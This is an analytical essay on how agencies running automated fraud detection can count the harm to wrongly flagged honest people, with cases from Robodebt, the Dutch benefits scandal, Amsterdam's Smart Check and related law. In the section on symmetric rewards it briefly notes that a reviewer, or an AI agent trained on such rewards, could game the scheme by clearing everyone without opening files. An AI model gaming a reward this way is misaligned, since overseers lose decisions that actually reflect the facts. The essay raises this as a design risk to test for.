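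| Case | Total paid or agreed | Shared among | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| British child benefit | £3,200 | 51 people compensated | £63 |
| Michigan | $20 million | 49,910 people accused | $400 |
| Robodebt, first settlement | A$112 million | 470,000 debts | A$240 |
| Robodebt, second settlement | A$475 million | about 125,000 claimants | A$3,800 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | over €1.7 billion | 43,753 recognised parents | about €40,000 |

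The Michigan average is useful only for comparing the cases, because the settlement covered people whose money the state had actually taken, and they received more than $400 each.

A Federal Court judge approved the second Robodebt settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement brought the scheme's total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion. The people who represented the others in court receive between A$20,000 and A$25,000 each. In September, the government announced a law to exempt compensation for the false welfare debts from tax and income tests, so that it would not reduce anyone's welfare payments, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

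The Dutch figures come from the government's answers to parliament's finance committee, published as *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2026). About 60 percent of recognised parents received exactly €30,000 after a full assessment, so the other 40 percent must have received about €56,000 on average. Nearly 1,900 parents got more than €90,000.

### Why the payments are a poor measure of harm

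Dutch parents received well over ten times as much as Australian claimants, partly because the Dutch figure includes refunds and partly because the harm was greater. A Dutch family could owe tens of thousands of euros, while the average Robodebt refund was about A$1,500. But payment amounts also depend in large part on factors that have little to do with harm.

The second Robodebt settlement was more than four times as large as the first, although both compensated people for the same scheme and claimants' losses had not quadrupled in between. The Royal Commission had meanwhile uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, which gave the claimants' lawyers a stronger case.

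In December 2020, the Dutch cabinet made a political decision to set €30,000 as the minimum compensation for parents who had wrongly lost at least €1,500. A parent who lost €1,500 could therefore receive as much as one who lost ten times that. Dutch MPs have asked the government why parents who claim further losses through SGH, a foundation, have received an average of about €73,000, compared with about €26,000 through an official committee. The two routes may cover different losses, but a researcher's estimate of the harm would depend heavily on which average they used.

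Compensation also reaches only the people whom officials recognise. Of the 43,753 Dutch parents, 14,805 failed a quick first check and were recognised only after a full one, so a measure of harm taken after the first check would have missed a third of the victims. Officials may also have recognised some parents wrongly, if NRC's disputed report is right. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, which helped to delay payments to real victims.

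Who counts as a victim is still changing. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a ruling, published on 25 November, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Any figure per parent omits the harm to children.

Finally, the money comes late. The Australian claimants were due to be paid by the end of 2026, for debts raised between 2015 and 2019. Dutch courts have ordered the redress organisation 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In September, SGH was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle 675 to finish by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). A payment ten years later can't restore a home a family has lost,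 and the years of waiting are a further harm that the original sum doesn't include.

A government's total spending is no better as a measure. The Dutch operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, or nearly €158,000 per recognised parent, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports a budget heading towards €12 billion. That money also pays for debt relief, support for families and the staff who assess claims. The total is still a good estimate of what the mistake cost the state, and an agency could reasonably add such costs to its own side of the formula.

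### Asking people, or measuring their lives

Economists have two other ways to put a value on harm. One is to find out what people would pay to avoid it. Suppose honest claimants have a 5 percent chance of a wrong flag, and each would pay £20 to reduce it to 4 percent. A hundred of them would together pay £2,000 to prevent, on average, one wrong flag, so economists would value the harm from a wrong flag at £2,000.

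Asking people what they would pay to avoid the risk of a wrong accusation gives low values for those who would suffer most, because they have little money to offer. A mother with £30 left for the week won't offer £20, however much she fears losing her benefit. Researchers can instead ask how much money people would want in return for accepting the risk. The answers don't depend on having cash to spare, but they are usually much higher. Both questions require people to imagine something that few of them have been through.

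The other approach is to measure how much worse people's lives become. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 per person per year, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Suppose a wrong accusation lowers someone's satisfaction by half a point for a year, which is roughly the effect British studies find for losing a job. The harm is then £6,500, about sixteen times the combined cost of Tom's interest and lost hours.

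This method counts fear and shame, which financial records miss. But it requires measuring the fall in wellbeing, and hardly any study has asked people about their lives both before and after a wrong accusation. People also adapt, so a family that has grown used to a worse flat may give the same score as before, although it is still worse off. Different methods can also give very different results. In the Facebook trial, users wanted $100 to accept a change that made them, on average, slightly happier.

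Each method also has to deal with the fact that a fixed sum hurts a poor person more. A common assumption is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing a given share of one's income hurts equally at any level. A person with income *y* who loses *x* then suffers a loss of

ln(*y*) − ln(*y* − *x*).

On this scale, losing £500 in a month counts as a loss of 0.405 for someone with £1,500 and 0.087 for someone with £6,000, so it hurts the poorer person nearly five times as much. Treasury guidance has used a slightly steeper curve, multiplying a loss by (median income / own income)^1.3. For a household on half the median income, a £2,000 loss counts as about £4,900. Applying this weighting to the earlier example would raise the threshold for stopping a claim from 73 to 87 percent. Benefit agencies deal mainly with poor people, so they would need to make this adjustment in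 most of their cases.

### How far the threshold moves

Robodebt provides both a low and a high estimate of the harm to a wrongly accused person. If that harm is *H*, and a review costs the agency from the earlier examples A$50 and a fraud costs it A$800, the threshold is (*H* + 50) / (*H* + 800).

| Estimate of harm | *H* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harm left out | A$0 | 6% |
| First settlement | A$240 | 28% |
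| First settlement, plus an average debt that nobody refunds | A$1,770 | 71% |
| Both settlements | about A$4,000 | 84% |

A range from 28 to 84 percent may seem too wide to be useful. But an agency doesn't need to know *H* exactly. It needs to know whether *H* is above or below the point where its decision changes, and it can find that point by setting the threshold equal to the probability of fraud, *p*, and solving for *H*:

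*H* = (800*p* − 50) / (1 − *p*).

In the caseload used earlier, the model gave 2,000 claims a 15 percent probability of fraud. Stopping them is justified only if it does less than A$82 of harm to each honest claimant, which is less than a day's pay at the minimum wage. Every estimate in the table except zero is well above that, so the agency can leave those claims alone, and spare 1,700 honest people, without deciding which estimation method is best.

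The 500 claims with an 80 percent probability of fraud are harder to decide because the estimates of harm fall on both sides of the break-even point of A$2,950. If the harm is A$240, stopping these claims produces a net benefit of A$271,000. If it is A$4,000, stopping them produces a net loss of A$105,000. These are the cases where a better estimate of the harm would be worth paying for.

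## Ways to keep the harm on the cost side

Once an agency has a rough figure for the harm, it can put a price on each wrong flag, as in the examples so far. Or it can limit the share of honest people it flags and catch as much fraud as it can within that limit, without having to decide what harms such as four months without rent money are worth in pounds.

### A price or a ceiling

Statisticians call the use of a ceiling Neyman–Pearson classification. If *f* is the share of honest people whom the system flags and α is the ceiling, the rule is to

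minimise missed violations, subject to *f* ≤ α.

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, argue for fixing one error rate and then making the other as low as possible, because the costs of errors are usually unknown and pricing them is "sometimes difficult or immoral". Doctors often do this with screening tests because they can't easily price a patient's anxiety or pain, as Huang (2026) points out in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*.

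A price and a ceiling can lead to identical decisions, but they go wrong in different ways. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) describes the same choice in climate policy. A tax fixes the cost of the last unit of emissions cut but leaves the total cut uncertain, and a quota does the reverse.

In the earlier caseload of 100,000 claims, the model gives 500 claims an 80 percent probability of fraud and 2,000 claims a 15 percent probability. One agency prices a wrong stop at £60 and another at £2,000. A third sets no price but stops no more than 100 honest people, about 0.1 percent of honest claimants. The table shows fraud prevented minus reviews and harm, for different levels of actual harm per wrong stop.

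| True harm per wrong stop | Price of £60 | Price of £2,000 | Ceiling of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | £327,000 | £289,000 | £289,000 |
| £2,000 | −£3,165,000 | £95,000 | £95,000 |
| £4,000 | −£6,765,000 | −£105,000 | −£105,000 |
| £2,000, with ten times as many claims at 80 percent | −£2,310,000 | £950,000 | £95,000 |

The ceiling protects claimants when an agency badly underestimates the harm. The last row shows its weakness. A wave of fraud has produced 5,000 highly suspicious claims, and the agency with the ceiling can stop only 500 of them, although stopping the rest would do more good than harm. An agency could use a price for ordinary decisions and add a ceiling in case the price is too low.

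Choosing the ceiling is still a judgement about harm, because an agency that set it at 1,800 people would stop the same claims as the agency with the £60 price.

### Keeping to a ceiling

If engineers fit a model and choose its threshold on the same data, some of the model's apparent success is luck. Huang shows that a classifier tuned to meet its limit exactly on the training data will, on average, miss the limit on new cases.

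The usual way to limit false flags is to set aside some people known to be honest, score them with the finished model, and set the threshold above all or nearly all of their scores. To be 95 percent confident of flagging at most 1 percent of honest people, an agency needs to set aside at least 299, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5 percent. With only 299, the threshold must be at least as high as their highest score. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent requires 2,995 people.

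Finding people "known to be honest" is the hard part. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies ceilings set on mislabelled data. In one of its simulated examples, put in terms of fraud, the ceiling on the share of honest people flagged is 5 percent, but 15 percent of the people recorded as honest are undetected fraudsters. Their high scores push the threshold up, so the system flags only about 0.6 percent of honest people but misses 70 percent of the fraud, compared with 36 percent if the labels were right.

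The opposite mistake, recording honest people as frauds, harms flagged people more. In the example of the unanswered letters, the retrained model flagged 90 honest people, but the agency's records listed only nine of them as honest, the ones who had cleared themselves. An agency that checked its ceiling against those records could exceed it tenfold without noticing.

An agency may want to limit missed fraud as well as wrongful flags. When honest and dishonest cases look alike, no single threshold can satisfy both limits. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, let the system leave unclear cases undecided so that a person can look at them. They tested this on the records of 6,172 people in Florida, predicting who would reoffend within two years. The system left 64 percent of people undecided on average when both error rates were limited to 25 percent, and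 96 percent when the limits were 20 percent.

Those figures show how many verdicts would otherwise depend on weak evidence. But the limits apply only to the cases the system decides. An agency that withheld money from everyone in the undecided group could stay below its ceiling and still leave most honest claimants unpaid.

### Paying for correct decisions in both directions

An organisation can reward every correct decision, including decisions to clear someone, instead of penalising wrong flags, and give no credit for penalties in themselves. The lender's objective in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* takes this form, scoring 1 for accepting a qualified applicant or turning down an unqualified one, and 0 for either mistake.

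If a reviewer earns *a* for a right flag and *c* for a right clearance, Elkan's formula puts the threshold at

*c* / (*a* + *c*).

If the agency pays the same amount for a correct flag as for a correct clearance, the threshold is 50 percent. To raise it to the 73 percent that fits a £2,000 harm, the agency would have to pay 2.7 times as much for a correct clearance as for a correct flag.

Paying Medicare's WISeR vendors a fee they could earn by approving valid requests would go further than their present duty to repay fees on reversal. In a benefits review, the same principle makes finding a claimant who is underpaid by £40 a month count as much as finding one who is overpaid by £40, whereas under a savings target the underpaid claimant counts as a loss.

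Symmetric rewards have two weaknesses. If correct flags and correct clearances earn the same payment and only 1 percent of claims are fraudulent, a reviewer can earn 99 percent of the maximum by clearing everybody without opening a file. The organisation also has to find out which decisions were correct. If it assumes that every flag without a successful appeal was right, it is again rewarding reviewers for penalties. A developer who trains an AI agent this way would still need to test what goal the agent had learned.

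### Checks before penalties

An agency can keep paying Tom while a caseworker searches payroll records, phones him, and writes to both his old and new addresses. It would stop his payments only if these checks didn't clear him.

The drawback of paying claimants during a check is that fraudsters get paid for longer. Suppose the check takes a month, the claim pays £500 a month, and a month without money does an honest claimant £200 of harm. If *p* is the probability of fraud, paying during the check loses *p* × £500 to fraud on average, and suspending payments first does (1 − *p*) × £200 of harm. Suspending first is better only when *p* is above 200/700, or 29 percent. If the agency can later recover half of what it paid to fraudsters, that threshold rises to 44 percent. A flag with the 39 percent precision of HMRC's first child benefit rollout would fall between the two thresholds, so whether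 to suspend first can depend on how much the agency can recover.

For a bank, the reversible step may be to delay the transfer, because it can release the money an hour later but often can't recover a pensioner's savings from a swindler.

Milder first steps also tempt operators to flag more people. An operator that treats a check as harmless is in effect counting the harm of a wrong flag as zero again, even though the check may involve bank statements, interviews and home visits.

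### Random audits

An enforcer can't tell whether any of these remedies is working unless it knows how many of its flags are wrong. Ordinary investigations are a poor guide because they cover only the people investigators chose. In Italy, the criteria for choosing which firms to audit are confidential, so researchers can't use them to correct for differences between audited firms and other firms, according to *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019), a study of value-added tax.

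The enforcer can instead choose cases at random and establish the facts of each. Suppose it expects about 5 percent of its flags to be wrong and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. It needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases.

Carefully investigating 1,825 people at £200 each costs £365,000. A small agency may not flag that many people in a year, but a sample of 100 would be enough to expose a system as bad as the one in the unanswered-letters example.

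To measure missed violations too, the enforcer has to investigate people it had no reason to suspect. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this with about 15,000 tax returns a year, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). The IRS uses the results to train a model that helps select other returns for audit, and it leaves the findings of ordinary audits out of the training data. Unlike the model in the unanswered-letters example, this one is therefore not trained on its own flags.

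Random audits are hard to justify in a budget because they usually bring in less money than audits of suspicious returns. The IRS had been doing fewer random audits and was under pressure to cut the number further.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these remedies at once. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to choose which new welfare applications to investigate. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those they did. They expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

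The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 details about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and left out age, gender and nationality. The type of model let staff see which details had raised a score.

A flag did not stop anyone's benefit. One employee checked whether the case needed investigation, a colleague investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision. The city described these steps in its public record of the system, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register.

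The city also had to decide what counted as fair treatment. The original model's results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show how much depended on that choice.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
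| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, a model generally can't satisfy all four measures at once. Amsterdam chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants because it was concerned about what happened to people it investigated without cause.

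Because of that choice, the city's test measured how the harm was distributed across groups, but not how much harm there was. A model that wrongly flagged a third of every group would have passed. The aim of investigating fewer people was supposed to limit the total harm.

Before the model affected anyone, investigators re-examined past applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Officials also measured the bias of their own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

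The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, for example by giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was about 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It also had a new bias. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. In November the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, which had cost about €535,000.

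The low threshold explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for the pilot. If the scores were true probabilities in training data that was half "investigation-worthy", and the real share was 7 percent, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9 percent chance of needing investigation. Under those assumptions, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56 percent chance.

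A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the new bias, although the bias may have been partly chance. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, for example, chance alone could often have produced a gap that large.

People involved still disagree about what the project showed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the idea was wrong from the start. He asks why Amsterdam doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied.

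The city's council of benefit recipients and advocates had reached a similar view in March 2022. It noted that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, called the use of an algorithm disproportionate and asked the city to stop. The city made some of the changes the council wanted, such as dropping age from the model, but went ahead with the project. A summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input as "valuable" but doesn't mention its request to stop. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists equal treatment and effectiveness among its advantages.

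Smart Check is good evidence that testing can stop a harmful system early. Amsterdam found the problems with its system within months, while Michigan took years to admit to its own, and far fewer people were affected in Amsterdam. Smart Check is weaker evidence that no such model could work, because a badly set threshold and a short pilot would have spoiled a good model's results too. But the council's objection doesn't depend on the pilot, because if 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, even a much better model would send investigators to many honest people.

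### Laws that make the enforcer pay

Amsterdam's officials chose to count the harm, but a law could require agencies to do so. Suppose the agency in the earlier examples had to pay £2,000 to every honest person whose claim it stopped. Its threshold would rise from 6 to 73 percent even if its managers cared only about the budget. But the agency would pay only when somebody proved the mistake. If one in ten wrongly flagged people appeals and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the average payment per wrongly flagged person is £160 and the threshold is 22 percent. Restoring the 73 percent threshold would require an award of £25,000 for each successful appeal.

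Most existing laws regulate how the enforcer decides and don't charge it for each error. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. National law can make exceptions if it includes safeguards. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A fraud flag that staff almost always follow might count for the same reason. Britain loosened its version of the rule in February 2026 and now allows most automated decisions if people can contest them and ask for a person to intervene.

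Courts can also strike down a whole system. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, on the basis of privacy rather than the number of wrong flags. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy.

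The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who gets, keeps or must repay essential benefits. Providers will have to manage the risks to people's rights, declare how accurate their systems are, and design them so that people can oversee them. These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the trade association Leaseurope. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

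Even then, organisations will face fines under the Act for neglecting these duties, not for each wrong flag, and each country will decide how far to fine its own public bodies. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so someone whose bank wrongly blocks a payment will have less protection than someone whose benefits stop.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the government's costs. This test is close to a verbal version of the threshold formula, and it includes the harm to the claimant. The court used it to decide that disability benefits could stop before a full hearing.

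Lower courts have applied due process to automated systems. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Michigan for automatically cutting off food assistance to people whose details matched an outstanding arrest warrant. It also found the state's notices inadequate. The same year, a federal judge in Idaho held that the formula the state used to set care budgets for disabled people was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

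These rulings are still good protection for people who can get to court, but Gilman argues that the rulings alone can't control automated enforcement. Hearings deal with one person at a time, compensation comes years after the harm, and due process binds governments but not the private companies that increasingly run government fraud systems.

For private health insurance, several states have passed laws about AI and refusals of care.

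| State | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only a doctor or other qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary | Since January 2025 |
| Texas | Reviewers may not use automated systems to make refusals, even in part | Since September 2025 |
| Maryland | AI may not refuse care, and must use the patient's own medical information | Since October 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds | Since January 2026 |
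| Arizona | A medical director must personally review each such refusal | Since July 2026 |

The Texas law exempts fraud detection. None of these laws covers WISeR, which is part of a federal programme, or makes insurers pay more for a wrong refusal than for a right one. They mostly rely on a clinician's judgement, but if a rule required only a signature, a doctor could satisfy it by spending 1.2 seconds on each refusal, the time ProPublica reported at Cigna.

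### Deterrence and the cost to the budget

The main objection to all these remedies is that they help people who cheat. Every extra check takes staff time, and a higher threshold lets more fraud through. Weak controls can lead to large losses. Gilman notes that fraudsters took between 11 and 15 percent of unemployment benefits paid in the United States during the pandemic. The IRS has estimated that Americans underpay their taxes by $441 billion a year, so choosing audits even slightly less efficiently could cost a lot.

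Counting harm to honest people doesn't always weaken deterrence. Deterrence depends on the difference between what a person can expect to lose by cheating and what she can expect to lose by being honest. Suppose everyone flagged pays a £2,000 penalty, and the system flags 90 percent of cheats and 5 percent of honest people. Cheating then costs £1,800 on average and honesty £100, a difference of £1,700. If the agency lowers its threshold and flags 95 percent of cheats and 20 percent of honest people, the difference falls to £1,500, so people have less reason to be honest even though the agency catches more cheats.

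This argument is strongest when many honest people get penalties and know they might. When wrong flags are rare, a lower threshold usually increases deterrence.

Heavier penalties would also have done little to stop organised pandemic fraud. Gilman describes gangs that used stolen identities to claim benefits in several states. A debt notice may then go to the person whose identity was stolen. Checking identities before paying would stop more of this fraud, and it would harm honest claimants less than accusing them afterwards, if the checks were quick and people without the usual documents could pass them.

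Evidence from real changes in enforcement is mixed. Bullying and harassment rose slightly after Meta began requiring more confidence before removing posts, and HMRC expects its child benefit checks to save less than the government predicted. But Robodebt's shortcuts did not even save money.

In the caseload of 100,000 claims, counting the harm costs the agency's budget a net £140,000, because the agency loses £240,000 more to fraud but saves £100,000 on reviews. In return, 1,700 honest people keep their payments.
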